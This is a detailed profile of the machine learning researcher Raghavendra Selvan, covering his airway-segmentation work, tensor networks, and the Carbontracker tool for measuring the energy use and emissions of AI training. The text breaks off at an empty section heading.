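# Raghavendra Selvan: from medical image segmentation to sustainable machine learning

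## Education, posts and collaborators

Raghavendra Selvan is a machine learning researcher in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Copenhagen. He trained as an electronics engineer in Bangalore, India, and wrote his doctoral thesis on extracting lung airways from chest scans. He now works mainly on the energy use, carbon emissions and wider impact of artificial intelligence. Outside medical imaging, his best-known work is Carbontracker, a program he developed with two bachelor's students to measure and predict the emissions from training AI models.

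Deep learning, the family of methods behind most recent AI, connects Selvan's work on lung scans with his work on carbon accounting. He took it up during his PhD because it worked on scans, and only later began to ask about the environmental impact of running it. Selvan (2025) recalls in *Sustainable AI* that a passage about datacentres, in a book he was reading on the train to work, prompted him to ask. His next papers on the subject, published in 2021 and 2022, examined the carbon footprint of deep learning models for medical imaging, the kind he and his colleagues were building.

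Image segmentation is marking which pixels of an image, or voxels (the small cubes that make up a 3D scan), belong to a given structure, such as an airway. A neural network is a mathematical model with layers of adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the model's outputs match a set of examples. A training run is one complete fitting of a model to data, and it usually takes many passes, or epochs, over the dataset. Training uses electricity, and generating that electricity adds to the carbon footprint. An activity's carbon footprint is its total greenhouse gas emissions, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect (CO2-equivalent, or CO2e). In his book, Selvan uses "machine learning" for all methods that learn from data, "deep learning" for the subset built on neural networks with many layers, and "AI" for the broader pursuit of machine intelligence,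 including its social and philosophical side.

### From Bangalore to Copenhagen

Selvan recalled in the University of Copenhagen's *Irritation took me somewhere entirely new* (2026) that he wanted to be an astronaut as a child and later wavered between medicine and engineering. He studied electronics and communication engineering at BMS Institute of Technology in Bangalore from 2005 to 2009. He learned to program, built circuits and worked on signal processing, the digital handling of sound, images and other measurements.

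As a student, Selvan joined the team that built StudSat, India's first pico-satellite (a satellite weighing about a kilogram or less). By the time it went into orbit on 12 July 2010, he had graduated and was working as a network solutions architect at MRO-TEK, a Bangalore company. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates that job from November 2009 to July 2011. He then returned to BMS as a lecturer for two years. In November 2011 he also began writing columns for the newspaper *The Hindu* and the magazine *Frontline*, which he continued until August 2015, well after he had left India.

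Selvan went to Chalmers University in Gothenburg in 2013 on a Swedish Institute scholarship to do a master's degree in communication engineering. He finished in June 2015 and started a PhD in medical image analysis at the University of Copenhagen that October. Deep learning was new to him. As he describes it, in signal processing the engineer programs the rules of the problem into the machine, whereas in AI the machine learns the rules from data. He came round to the second approach during an exchange in Amsterdam, after a heated argument with his host, the machine learning professor Max Welling.

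Selvan completed his PhD in November 2018 and stayed in the department, first as a research assistant for three months and then as a postdoctoral researcher in its Machine Learning Section from January 2019 to August 2020. His University of Copenhagen profile from the postdoc lists his interests as approximate Bayesian inference (estimating probabilities when the exact calculation would take too long), medical image analysis, and Bayesian tracking theory. It does not list sustainability, but he and his students built Carbontracker during the postdoc and published it in 2020, so his work on sustainability began as a side project.

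### The assistant professorship

In September 2020 Selvan became an assistant professor, splitting the post between the Machine Learning Section and Ole Kiehn's laboratory in the university's Department of Neuroscience. An undated speaker's biography for the Danish engineering weekly Ingeniøren, *Raghavendra Selvan*, lists him in the Machine Learning Section and the university's Data Science Laboratory but not in Kiehn's. By spring 2026 his website listed only the Machine Learning Section, so the joint post may have ended.

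The post probably became tenure-track, meaning that it leads to a permanent position if the holder passes an assessment, between September 2022 and October 2023. Selvan calls himself "Assistant Professor" in his CV, whose latest entries date from 2022. The department uses the same title in an advertisement with a deadline of 15 September 2022, ELLIS's *Postdoc in Sustainable Machine Learning*. By 13 October 2023 he was "Tenure-Track Assistant Professor", in the University of Copenhagen's *The increasing carbon footprint of AI is a challenge* (2023). The dating is uncertain because people often leave out "tenure-track", and the 2023 article itself uses both forms. In August 2022 the department was also advertising three machine learning posts at tenure-track level or above, in ELLIS's *Tenure Track Assistant / Associate / Full Professorship in Machine Learning* (2022). Selvan may plausibly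 have reached the tenure track through one of these posts, but the advertisement names no candidates.

Selvan still seems to be an Assistant Professor (Tenure-track). He listed that title on his website in spring 2026, and no sign of a promotion has appeared after May 2026.

### Mice, nanoparticles and lake beds

Selvan's years with Kiehn's group led to a series of studies on what goes wrong in the spinal cord early in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neuron disease, before the nerve cells that drive the muscles die. In 2021 the neuroscientist Ilary Allodi, Kiehn, Selvan and two others reported that, in a mouse model of the disease, walking problems occurred alongside a loss of connections from V1 interneurons, which inhibit motor neurons, to fast motor neurons. According to a 2024 paper, the inhibitory neurons of the spinal cord degenerated before both the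 motor neurons and the excitatory neurons. The same year Allodi, Selvan and nine others, without Kiehn, reported that stabilising the connections between V1 interneurons and motor neurons improved the animals' movement. This last result matters most because it goes beyond correlation and identifies something a treatment might act on, though so far only in mice.

In *Projects*, Selvan lists a 2021 paper with Kiehn, Allodi and two others on segmenting microscope images when only a few labelled examples exist. He and Kiehn also contributed to a 2023 study that identified a group of neurons in the mouse brainstem that can stop all movement. Selvan most likely contributed the image analysis to this work.

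Selvan's chemistry collaboration with Kirsten Jensen, which began in 2020, uses machine learning to work out the atomic structure of materials from X-ray scattering. Chemists fire X-rays at a material and record how they scatter. From the pattern they can compute a pair distribution function, a curve showing how often two atoms lie at each distance apart. Calculating the curve from a known structure is routine, but working out the structure from the curve is hard, especially for nanoparticles. Jensen, Selvan and their colleagues train generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data, to propose structures that fit the measurement. They started with nanoparticles made of a single metal. They followed this in 2023 with DeepStruc, which they presented only as a step "towards structure solution", and in 2025 with deCIFer, which uses a language model to predict crystal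 structures from powder diffraction data. The group also released CHILI, a large dataset of inorganic nanomaterials, for others to train models on.

Selvan has also worked on one-off projects. In 2023 Kenneth Thorø Martinsen, Kaj Sand-Jensen and Selvan used deep learning to predict the shape of lake beds from the surrounding terrain. Selvan has worked with other groups on plant roots, insect signals and yeast.

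### The Pioneer Centre and ELLIS

Since 2022, Selvan has been an affiliate of the Pioneer Centre for AI (P1), Denmark's largest centre for artificial intelligence research. The science ministry set it up with the Danish National Research Foundation, four private foundations and five universities, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The Danish Pioneer Centre for AI marks its official opening*. Its grant is 352 million kroner for 2021 to 2034, according to the Danish National Research Foundation's *Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence*. Selvan's department hosts and administers the centre.

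Affiliation with the Pioneer Centre for AI brings invitations to talks and meetings, administrative and computing support, and the use of desks and rooms, but not a job. In return, the centre asks more senior affiliates to mentor students and review proposals and papers (Pioneer Centre for AI, *Affiliation*). Selvan has taken on a larger role, and in May 2026 he was one of three directors of the centre's Green AI programme, alongside Akhil Arora of Aarhus University and Pınar Tözün of the IT University of Copenhagen. The centre's *Green AI* sets out two themes for the programme, more efficient algorithms and the use of renewable energy to power AI, and describes a forum where people from machine learning, computer systems and industry can work on them together. In practice, the directors organise events. For the centre's *P1 Programs Workshop* (2026), they invited Laurent Bindschaedler of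 the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, who proposes rating generative AI by the number of statistical deaths per token (a small chunk of generated text).

Selvan's department belongs to the Copenhagen unit of ELLIS (the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems), a network of machine learning researchers with units in cities across Europe. He describes himself as affiliated with ELLIS but claims no particular rank, and his connection seems to be mostly through the department. His colleague Christian Igel is an ELLIS Fellow.

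### The SAINTS Lab and its funding

Selvan leads the SAINTS Lab, short for Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for Sciences. It develops AI methods for use in the sciences, particularly where they serve sustainability, and studies the sustainability of AI itself, including its social and economic effects.

Selvan's roster, *People*, apparently drawn up before the summer of 2025, lists eight current members of the group. Three worked on scientific problems. Frederik Johansen and Ulrik Friis-Jensen were doctoral students working on nanomaterials, and Jákup Svöðstein was taking a joint PhD with the University of the Faroe Islands on modelling fluid flow. The other five worked on making machine learning more efficient. Tong Chen and Bob Pepin were postdocs, and Pedram Bakhtiarifard was a research assistant. The two student assistants were Rasmus Løvstad, who worked on scheduling computing tasks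 according to their carbon footprint, and Jonathan Wenshøj, who worked on quantization, or storing a network's numbers with fewer bits. Dustin Wright, a postdoc in 2023, had already left but continued to publish with Selvan.

Students have done a good deal of the research. By 2022 Selvan had been the daily adviser on eight master's and ten bachelor's theses, and he reported that such projects had led to five peer-reviewed papers within twelve months.

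The SAINTS Lab held its first workshop, a half-day event in Copenhagen, on 6 March 2026. The programme of *Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for Sciences (SAINTS) 2026* (2026) included model compression, sharing graphics processors and a model of the Earth's vegetation.

Much of Selvan's funding comes from the European Union. In the preface to his book he thanks his partners in three EU projects, SustainML, EnrichMyData and DataPACT. SustainML is about designing models and hardware together so that machine learning systems use less energy over their whole life. His CV lists two EU grants from 2022 on which he led a work package, one of 4.3 million kroner for resource-efficient machine learning and one of 2.4 million for data pipelines that need few resources. Judging by their subjects and dates, these are probably the grants for SustainML and EnrichMyData. The Independent Research Fund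 Denmark, a public funder, also supports Selvan and his doctoral student Sophia Wilson, as they acknowledge in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026). Selvan has moved back towards medicine with a newer project, AIM@Cancer, to which he has contributed work on resource-efficient machine learning for radiotherapy since July 2025.

### Main collaborators

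Wilson took a master's in computational physics at the university's Niels Bohr Institute. Selvan and the climate scientist Jens Hesselbjerg Christensen supervised her thesis on whether building physical knowledge into a model can reduce the energy it needs. She began her PhD in August 2025 under Selvan and Erik Dam. She researches algorithms that need less data, computation and energy, as well as the harms of the AI industry, which include poor labour conditions according to Ingeniøren's *Sophia Natasha Wilson*. With her, Selvan has moved from studying the resources needed for computation towards those needed for data, the subject of two papers they released in 2026.

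Christian Igel, a professor in the department, has worked with Selvan mostly on efficiency. They advertised the SustainML postdoc together in 2022. They have also published with members of the lab on pruning (removing parts of a network that contribute little) and on considering energy when choosing a network's design. Igel also co-wrote some of the papers on the limits of efficiency.

Most of Gabrielle Samuel's papers with Selvan concern the carbon footprint of brain imaging research. Between 2023 and 2025, they worked with Nicholas Souter, Charlotte Rae and others to publish recommendations for neuroimaging researchers and then to measure the carbon footprint of processing functional MRI scans, which record brain activity. Selvan had already become the first chair of a working group on sustainable research pipelines at the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, a scientific society, in 2021.

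Erik Dam has worked with Selvan in nearly every area of his research. From 2020 to 2022 they adapted tensor networks to classify and segment medical images. Tensor networks are a technique from quantum physics for breaking very large arrays of numbers into small linked ones. Their first paper on this work was runner-up for best paper at the Medical Imaging with Deep Learning conference in 2020. Dam also co-wrote the 2022 paper on the carbon footprint of medical imaging models and several of the nanomaterials papers. Selvan credits him with having "championed and believed in me throughout my research career".

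Selvan's oldest collaboration is with Marleen de Bruijne and Jens Petersen, who co-authored his first airway paper in 2016 and the papers that followed, up to the main journal article in 2020. Petersen also joined the work on tensor networks and later studied generative models of medical images with Selvan and Julian Schön. De Bruijne's papers with Selvan are nearly all about the airways.

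## Extracting airways from chest scans

The airway tree is the set of branching tubes that carry air into the lungs. It begins at the windpipe and can fork about 23 times before it reaches the air sacs. Doctors want to see its shape mainly because of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways, thickens their walls and destroys the smallest ones. Selvan reports in his PhD thesis, *Extraction of Airways from Volumetric Data* (2018), that about 200 million people have COPD and that 3.5 million died from it in 2015.

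The standard test for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is spirometry, which measures what share of a full breath a patient can blow out in the first second. A share below 0.7 suggests blocked airflow. But the share stays normal if the first-second volume and the total volume shrink in proportion, and the test doesn't show where the damage is. A computed tomography (CT) scan, a 3D image built from X-rays, can show it. Selvan's thesis is about finding the airways in the scan, which has to be done before anyone can measure their width and wall thickness and check whether those measurements track the disease.

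The usual method was region growing. The program starts from one voxel in the windpipe (the seed point) and repeatedly adds similar neighbouring voxels until none are left. If a plug of mucus or a patch of noise interrupts an airway, the program stops there and misses everything beyond, even if the rest of the branch is clear. A looser similarity rule gets past some gaps, but it also lets the region leak out of the airways into the surrounding lung. These problems are worst in the small airways, where COPD does much of its damage. Even so, ten of the 15 entries in EXACT'09, a 2009 airway extraction competition, used some form of region growing.

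One of the better entries used a classifier to give each voxel a probability of lying inside an airway, then grew the region using those probabilities instead of raw brightness. Selvan used the same probability images as input to his own methods, so region growing on them was the baseline his methods had to outperform.

### Following several candidates at once

Selvan came to the PhD from signal processing, and his first method came from target tracking, where a program follows moving objects through noisy measurements. A program can follow an airway in the same way, one short step at a time. A simple tracker commits to the best-looking next step. In multiple hypothesis tracking, the program instead fits several short tubes to the image at each step, keeps the possible continuations of each, and looks six steps ahead before choosing the first step. It can therefore keep following a branch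 even if one or two steps fit the image poorly.

Ola Friman and colleagues had already used this approach for the arteries of the heart, with help from a user who clicked on the image. They scored each candidate tube by how strongly it stood out from its background, and thinner tubes scored lower. Visible airways in the lungs range from about 1 to 10 mm in radius, so a cut-off that suited the large ones threw out the small ones.

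*Extracting Tree-structures in CT data by Tracking Multiple Statistically Ranked Hypotheses* (Selvan, Petersen and colleagues, 2018) replaced the score with one based on rank. At each step the best candidate gets 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on, whatever the size of the airway. The program then averages these values along each path and drops any path below a threshold, which was tuned to 0.7. A path can therefore survive by alternating between the best and second-best candidates, which averages 0.75, but not by always taking the second-best, which averages 0.5. The drawback is that the best of a poor set of candidates also scores 1. Selvan argues that a poor candidate is unlikely to keep ranking first over several steps. That is reasonable for scattered noise, but less reassuring where every candidate is poor for several steps in a row.

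The results on airways were modest. Selvan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) presented an early version of the method in a workshop paper, *Extraction of airway trees using multiple hypothesis tracking and template matching*. It showed no substantial improvement over region growing on probability images. In the thesis, the average error on 16 test scans was 1.93 mm, against 3.96 mm for Friman's version and 2.06 mm for region growing. The improvement over region growing was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), although the thesis's closing chapter describes it as significant. The method did much better on heart arteries, where it raised the overlap with the true vessels from 67.6% to 91.8%.

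Multiple hypothesis tracking still needed a seed point. In 2017 Selvan and his supervisors tried starting from many places in the lung at once. They reduced the probability image to a set of blobs, each with a position and a radius, and ran a tracker through them forwards and then backwards, so that later blobs could correct earlier estimates. This procedure, called Bayesian smoothing, also gives an uncertainty for every estimate, which they used to discard branches that were too uncertain. Selvan reports that adding the remaining branches to a region-grown tree cut the error from 2.00 to 1.28 mm. However, the branches were not connected to each other, and the method did not determine which ones should be joined.

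### Both ways in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, Selvan and Max Welling disagreed about how to solve the airway problem. They had agreed to use signal processing, in which Welling was also a pioneer, but Welling then suggested deep learning, which Selvan doubted would help. Selvan told the University of Copenhagen that Welling persuaded him to solve the problem both ways, partly because "I am here to learn". The work led to two publications.

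These are almost certainly the two 2018 airway papers that list Welling as an author. In *Mean Field Network based Graph Refinement with application to Airway Tree Extraction* (2018), Selvan, Welling and colleagues wrote rules for what an airway looks like and had the computer tune the rules' weights. In *Extraction of Airways using Graph Neural Networks* (2018), Selvan and Welling worked with Thomas Kipf, also in Amsterdam, and had the computer learn the rules as well.

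Both papers treat airway extraction as graph refinement. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Graph refinement starts from a graph with too many edges and keeps only those that belong to the structure sought. A scan becomes a graph in four steps:

1. The classifier turns the scan into a probability image.
2. A blob detector picks out likely pieces of airway and estimates the position and radius of each.
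3. Bayesian smoothing turns these pieces into nodes. Each node has three numbers for position, one for radius and three for direction, plus an uncertainty for each of the seven, which makes 14 in all.
4. The program links every node to its ten nearest neighbours.

A typical scan gives about 8,000 nodes. Nearly all the links between them are wrong, since a node should have only two links if it is partway along an airway, one if it is at the tip of a branch, and three if it is at a fork.

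### The mean-field network

The hand-written rules are two scoring functions, called potentials, which give high scores when a set of links looks like an airway tree. The node potential scores each node separately. It adds a learned reward for having no links, one link or two, and adds nothing for having more. It also weighs the node's 14 features, which count more heavily when the node has more links.

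The pairwise potential scores a pair of nodes. Part of it rewards agreement, meaning that if node A has a link to B, B should have one to A. The rest compares the nodes' features through their differences and products, adding to the score if the nodes are linked and subtracting from it if they are not. The program divides the distance between two nodes by the sum of their radii, because neighbouring nodes lie further apart in a wide airway than in a narrow one.

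Ideally the program would work out the probability of every possible set of links, but there are far too many sets. The mean-field approximation instead gives each link its own probability, $\alpha$, and treats the links as independent. It then improves the probabilities in rounds:

$$\alpha_{kl}^{(t+1)} = \text{sigmoid}(\gamma_{kl})$$

Here $\alpha_{kl}$ is the probability, estimated at node $k$, that it has a link to node $l$, and $t$ is the round. $\gamma_{kl}$ adds up the evidence from the two potentials, using the probabilities from the previous round. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5.

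A neural network layer works in much the same way. It combines the previous layer's outputs using weights and passes the result through a function such as the sigmoid. Ten rounds of the update are therefore a ten-layer network with the same weights in every layer, so the standard method for training neural networks can tune the potentials. Selvan and his co-authors took this idea, called a mean-field network, from Yujia Li and Richard Zemel. The network has only 46 weights to tune, so a few dozen scans can be enough.

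An invented example with five nodes shows how the update can bridge a gap. A, B, C and D lie in a row along one airway, but a mucus plug sits between B and C. E is a stray blob beside D. The possible links are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. Suppose that the features give A–B and C–D a score of 2, D–E a score of −2, and B–C a score of 0, because the plug hides any evidence either way. Suppose also that a node earns a reward of 1 for having exactly two links, that the agreement weight is 1, and that all the other weights are zero. The sum then simplifies to

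$$\gamma_{kl} = \alpha_{ko} + (4\alpha_{lk} - 2) + 2\alpha_{lk}s_{kl}$$

where $o$ is $k$'s other neighbour, if it has one, and $s_{kl}$ is the feature score. Every probability starts at 0.5. For B's link to C, the first round gives 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62. By then B is 92% sure of its link to A, so the second round gives 0.92 + 0.49 + 0 = 1.41, which becomes 0.80.

| Invented link | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
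|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's estimate for B–A | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B's estimate for B–C (plugged) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D's estimate for D–E (stray) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The program keeps a link if both of its nodes assign it a value above 0.5, so it keeps B–C and drops D–E. B–C survives without direct support from the image because B and C each have one good link already and the rules favour a second, whereas region growing from A would have stopped at B.

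### Learning the messages

In the mean-field network, each node in effect sends its neighbours a message about its links, and Selvan's potentials determine what the message contains. A graph neural network also passes messages along the edges of a graph, but it learns their content from training examples.

The 2018 attempt at this went badly. The network learned a description of each node and linked two nodes if their descriptions were similar. Selvan and colleagues reported an error of 3.40 mm, against 1.70 mm for the mean-field network, so the evidence at this point supported Selvan's doubts. The mean-field figures are identical to the cross-validation averages in that method's own paper, which suggests that the two networks were not tested on exactly the same scans, but this is unlikely to explain a twofold difference. The researchers attributed the poor result to a shortage of labelled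 scans and to the network describing single nodes but not pairs.

The next version described the links between nodes. Small neural networks turn each node's features into eight numbers, then combine the numbers for each pair of linked nodes into a description of their link. The descriptions of all the links at each node are added up, and the process is repeated once. A last layer turns each link's description into a probability. Information can travel across two links, and adding more layers did not help. The network has about 3,150 weights.

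### The comparison with region growing and a U-Net

*Graph Refinement based Airway Extraction using Mean-Field Networks and Graph Neural Networks* (Selvan, Kipf and colleagues, 2018; published in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2020) tested both networks properly. The scans came from the Danish Lung Cancer Screening Trial, which made more than 10,000 low-dose scans of 2,052 current and former smokers, according to the slides for Selvan's thesis defence, also called *Extraction of Airways from Volumetric Data*. The experiment used 132 of these scans. An expert had checked the airways in 32, which the team used for the final training and testing. They trained the networks on 28 scans and tested them on the other four, repeating this until every scan had been in a test set. The remaining 100 scans had only automatic labels, and the team used them to choose settings and for preliminary training.

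The two main baselines were region growing on probability images, which is close to the EXACT'09 entry with the lowest false positive rate, and a 3D U-Net, a neural network that labels voxels directly and was becoming the standard tool for medical segmentation. The main error measure compares centrelines, the lines running down the middle of the airways. It averages two distances. The first is from points on the predicted centreline to the true one, and is large when the method adds false branches. The second is from points on the true centreline to the predicted one, and is large when the method misses branches.

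| Method | Invented branches (mm) | Missed branches (mm) | Average error (mm) | Tree length found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region growing | 2.94 | 6.76 | 4.85 | 73.2% | 4.9% |
| Bayesian smoothing plus region growing | 2.83 | 4.60 | 3.71 | 73.6% | 7.9% |
| 3D U-Net | 3.54 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 75.6% | 6.5% |
| Mean-field network | 3.61 | 3.12 | 3.36 | 74.5% | 8.6% |
| Graph neural network | 2.22 | 2.88 | 2.55 | 81.9% | 7.8% |

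Welling's suggestion worked, but only after a redesign. The graph neural network then clearly outperformed the U-Net on average error and on the length of airway tree it found. It trained in 12 minutes per round of testing, after an hour of preparing the graphs, while the U-Net took about four days.

The case for the mean-field network is weaker, since it found slightly less of the tree than the U-Net and had the highest false positive rate of the five methods. Selvan and colleagues credit most of the gains to graph refinement rather than to the Bayesian smoothing that prepares the nodes. Their figures only partly support this, because smoothing alone reduced the error from 4.85 to 3.71 mm, about three quarters of the mean-field network's improvement over region growing and half of the graph neural network's. They also write in the abstract that both networks find more branches "with fewer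 false positives". This is true of the graph neural network when false positives are measured by distance, but region growing had the lowest false positive rate.

The comparison with the U-Net may somewhat favor the graph methods, since the paper describes preliminary training on the extra 100 scans for them but not for the U-Net. The expert made the reference trees by correcting the output of two older programs, so a method would be penalized for finding a branch that both programs had missed. Errors can't be compared directly between papers, since region growing has an error of 2.80 mm in the first mean-field paper and 4.85 mm here, on 32 scans from the same trial.

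The experiment did not show that the methods work on other scanners or other kinds of patient, or that finding more branches improves the diagnosis of COPD. Neither network reliably produced a single connected tree. Selvan wrote in his thesis that the methods might not be ready for clinics because each scan needed so much preparation. He expected the best results to come from combining convolutional networks such as the U-Net, which recognise local detail well, with graphs to connect the pieces. His publication list includes a joint U-Net and graph neural network for airways in 2019 and a paper using 3D convolutional networks in 2021.

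In 2025–2026, researchers mostly segment airways with 3D U-Nets and similar networks trained directly on labelled scans. Much of their work aims to keep thin branches unbroken, and they use graphs mainly to repair or label the airway tree after segmentation.

### Tensor networks

While Selvan was a postdoc, he and Erik Dam turned to tensor networks, which replace one very large array of numbers (a tensor) with many small linked ones.

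The enormous tensor here comes from a way of making a simple classifier more powerful. In *Tensor Networks for Medical Image Classification*, Selvan and Dam (2020) turn the brightness $x$ of each pixel into two numbers, $\cos(\pi x/2)$ and $\sin(\pi x/2)$. They then form every possible product that uses one number from each pixel. With $N$ pixels there are $2^N$ products, and the classifier needs a weight for each product and each class, which is about $10^{3010}$ weights for a 100 × 100 image and two classes. A chain of small tensors, one per pixel, can approximate these weights, and its size grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of doubling with each one.

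Earlier versions unrolled the whole image into a single line of pixels, which loses much of the image's layout, and worked on images of at most 28 × 28 pixels. Selvan and Dam's model, LoTeNet, unrolls only small patches. It summarises each patch, arranges the summaries into a smaller image, and repeats this over three layers.

They tested LoTeNet on two public datasets. One task was to detect tumour tissue in microscope images, and the other was to predict whether at least three of four radiologists had marked a lesion in a patch of a chest CT scan. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. On the chest scans, LoTeNet scored 0.874 and DenseNet, a convolutional network, scored 0.829. On the microscope images, LoTeNet scored 0.943 and DenseNet 0.962. The DenseNet had only four layers, so the chest result does not show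 that tensor networks beat the best convolutional networks of the time.

The saving in memory was much larger. LoTeNet used 0.7 to 0.8 GB of GPU memory and DenseNet used 10.5 GB, even though LoTeNet had more weights (about a million, compared with 120,000). Convolutional networks use most of their memory to store intermediate versions of the image, which LoTeNet does not keep. Selvan, Dam and other colleagues then applied tensor networks to 3D images in *Locally orderless tensor networks for classifying two- and three-dimensional medical images* (2020) and to segmentation in *Patch-based Medical Image Segmentation using Matrix Product State Tensor Networks* (2021). The 2020 comparison with DenseNet did not include electricity use, which Selvan and two students began to measure the same year.

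## Measuring and reducing the footprint of machine learning

In the spring of 2019, Selvan was reading James Bridle's *New Dark Age* on the train. He writes that he then searched the literature on the energy use of deep learning and found "no noticeable efforts in this direction". Later that year he developed Carbontracker with his students Lasse Wolff Anthony and Benjamin Kanding. By 2025 it had 150,000 downloads.

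His recollection may be right for that spring, but not for the whole of 2019. That year Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the financial cost and environmental impact of developing language models, and Alexandre Lacoste and colleagues released an online emissions calculator. Either may have appeared after he looked. In January 2020 Peter Henderson and colleagues released a tracking program that worked much as Carbontracker does. Carbontracker added a forecast, so that a researcher could stop a training run early if its predicted footprint was too large.

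### How Carbontracker works

A researcher adds a few lines to a training script, and Carbontracker runs alongside the training. The version that Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, described works in five steps:

1. It repeatedly reads the power drawn by the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation, the main processor (CPU) and the memory. It gets these readings from software interfaces for Nvidia and Intel hardware. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) puts the accuracy of the Nvidia readings at about 5%.
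2. It multiplies each component's average power in an epoch by the length of the epoch, and adds up the results.
3. It multiplies the total by a factor for cooling and power delivery, called power usage effectiveness (PUE). This is all the energy a datacentre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The default was 1.58, the world average for 2018.
4. After the first epoch, it forecasts the whole run by assuming that every later epoch will take the same time and energy.
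5. It multiplies energy by carbon intensity, the grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. For Denmark and Great Britain it fetches the current figure every 15 minutes. For other places it uses an average.

In symbols, the energy $E$ and the carbon footprint $C$ are

$$E = \text{PUE} \sum_{e} \sum_{d} P_{de} T_e \qquad\qquad C = E \times I$$

where $P_{de}$ is the average power of component $d$ during epoch $e$, $T_e$ is the length of that epoch, and $I$ is the carbon intensity.

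Carbontracker underestimated both the energy use and the carbon intensity of one 100-epoch training run in Copenhagen. It forecast 1.16 kWh at 54.1 g/kWh, or 63 g of CO2e. The run used 1.33 kWh at 58.3 g/kWh, or 78 g, about as much as a new car emits over 650 metres.

The third step is the crudest because it uses a default PUE. Google reported a PUE of 1.10 for its datacentres in 2020, so the default would overstate energy use there by 44%. Users can change the default if they know the right value. Carbontracker also leaves out emissions from making the hardware, which are hard to estimate. It ignores carbon offsets because its developers wanted to encourage people to emit less in the first place.

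### How accurate the figures are

To test the forecasts, Anthony and colleagues trained two kinds of segmentation network on three medical datasets. They compared the forecast after one epoch with Carbontracker's own measurements of the full run. The forecasts were off by 0.8–4.6% for duration, 4.9–19.1% for energy and 7.3–19.9% for emissions. One reason for the errors is that the first epoch often uses less energy than later ones. GPUs accounted for only 50–60% of the energy, so a tool that measures only GPUs would miss much of it.

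Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models*, compared seven tools and checked several, including Carbontracker, against independent readings from wattmeters, which measure all the electricity a machine draws. Before the PUE factor was applied, Carbontracker reported 64–90% of the metered energy, while CodeCarbon, a similar program, reported 80–102%. Some shortfall is expected because Carbontracker does not measure the energy used by parts such as fans and disks.

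The PUE factor can then make the figure too high. On a personal computer, which has no datacentre cooling, Carbontracker reported 0.52 kWh with the factor applied, while the wattmeter measured 0.40 kWh. The test by Bouza Heguerte and colleagues did support the forecasting method, because energy use per epoch stayed nearly constant. Running Carbontracker added only about 1% to energy use.

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) reports errors of up to 40% across hundreds of experiments for established estimation methods, including CodeCarbon. These tools are probably good enough to distinguish a model that uses little energy from one that uses a lot, especially on the same machine, but a difference of 10% or 20% between two laboratories' figures means very little.

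Tools differ partly in what they count. Carbontracker includes the power a machine would draw while idle, on the grounds that the machine would not have to exist without its users. Idle consumption can be most of the total. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues measured an eight-GPU server using 280 Wh during a short training run that did not keep it busy, and 204 Wh over the same length of time with nothing running.

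### From one training run to 46,179

A worked example comes from the 2026 paper by Sophia Wilson, Selvan and three others, *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. Carbontracker measured 0.394 kWh per epoch on one Nvidia A100 GPU. They took 300 epochs as a typical run and 445 g/kWh as the world's average carbon intensity:

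$$0.394 \text{ kWh} \times 300 = 118 \text{ kWh}$$

$$118 \text{ kWh} \times 445 \text{ g/kWh} \approx 53 \text{ kg CO}_2\text{e}$$

The same run would emit far less in Lesotho and far more in Turkmenistan. The last column multiplies each result by the paper's estimate of 46,179 ImageNet training runs between 2017 and 2025, which together used 5.46 GWh.

| Electricity | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | One run (kg CO2e) | 46,179 runs (tonnes CO2e) |
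|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | 21 | 2.5 | 115 |
| World average | 445 | 53 | 2,429 |
| Turkmenistan | 1,310 | 155 | 7,150 |

Moving the run elsewhere changes its emissions by a factor of 62, far more than any error in the energy readings. Timing has a smaller effect. Anthony and colleagues found that, during one week of May 2020, training in Denmark's cleanest hours could emit as little as a quarter of what it would at peak hours.

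To estimate the number of runs, Wilson and colleagues started with papers accepted at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2022. They had ChatGPT read the papers that mentioned ImageNet and judge which involved training a model on it from scratch. They checked 40 of its answers by hand and found one mistake, which gave them a margin of error of 2.5%. They then extended the trend to 2025 and applied the resulting shares to the number of publications in all fields that mention ImageNet.

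The calculation contains two mistakes. The method in the text uses the share of ImageNet-mentioning papers that trained from scratch, but the published tables use the share of all accepted papers, which is about a third as large. The tables also apply the yearly shares in reverse order, so 2017 gets the 2025 share, and so on. Fixing only the order gives about 41,000 runs and 4.85 GWh, while fixing both mistakes gives about 115,000 runs and 13.6 GWh.

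Wilson and colleagues call their estimate a strict lower bound, because many training runs never lead to a paper. The figure of 5.46 GWh may still be a lower bound, but the method does not guarantee it. Researchers at ICLR develop new methods, so they have more reason to train from scratch than a biologist who mentions ImageNet because she downloaded a model already trained on it. Applying ICLR's share to every field therefore probably overcounts. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude, somewhere in the gigawatt-hours.

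Anthony and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 189,000 kWh, as much as 1,600 of these ImageNet runs. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, that is 85 tonnes of CO2e. The estimate is almost certainly too low, because they assumed that the GPUs ran at their maximum speed throughout and counted only the GPUs' energy use.

### The cost of medical imaging models

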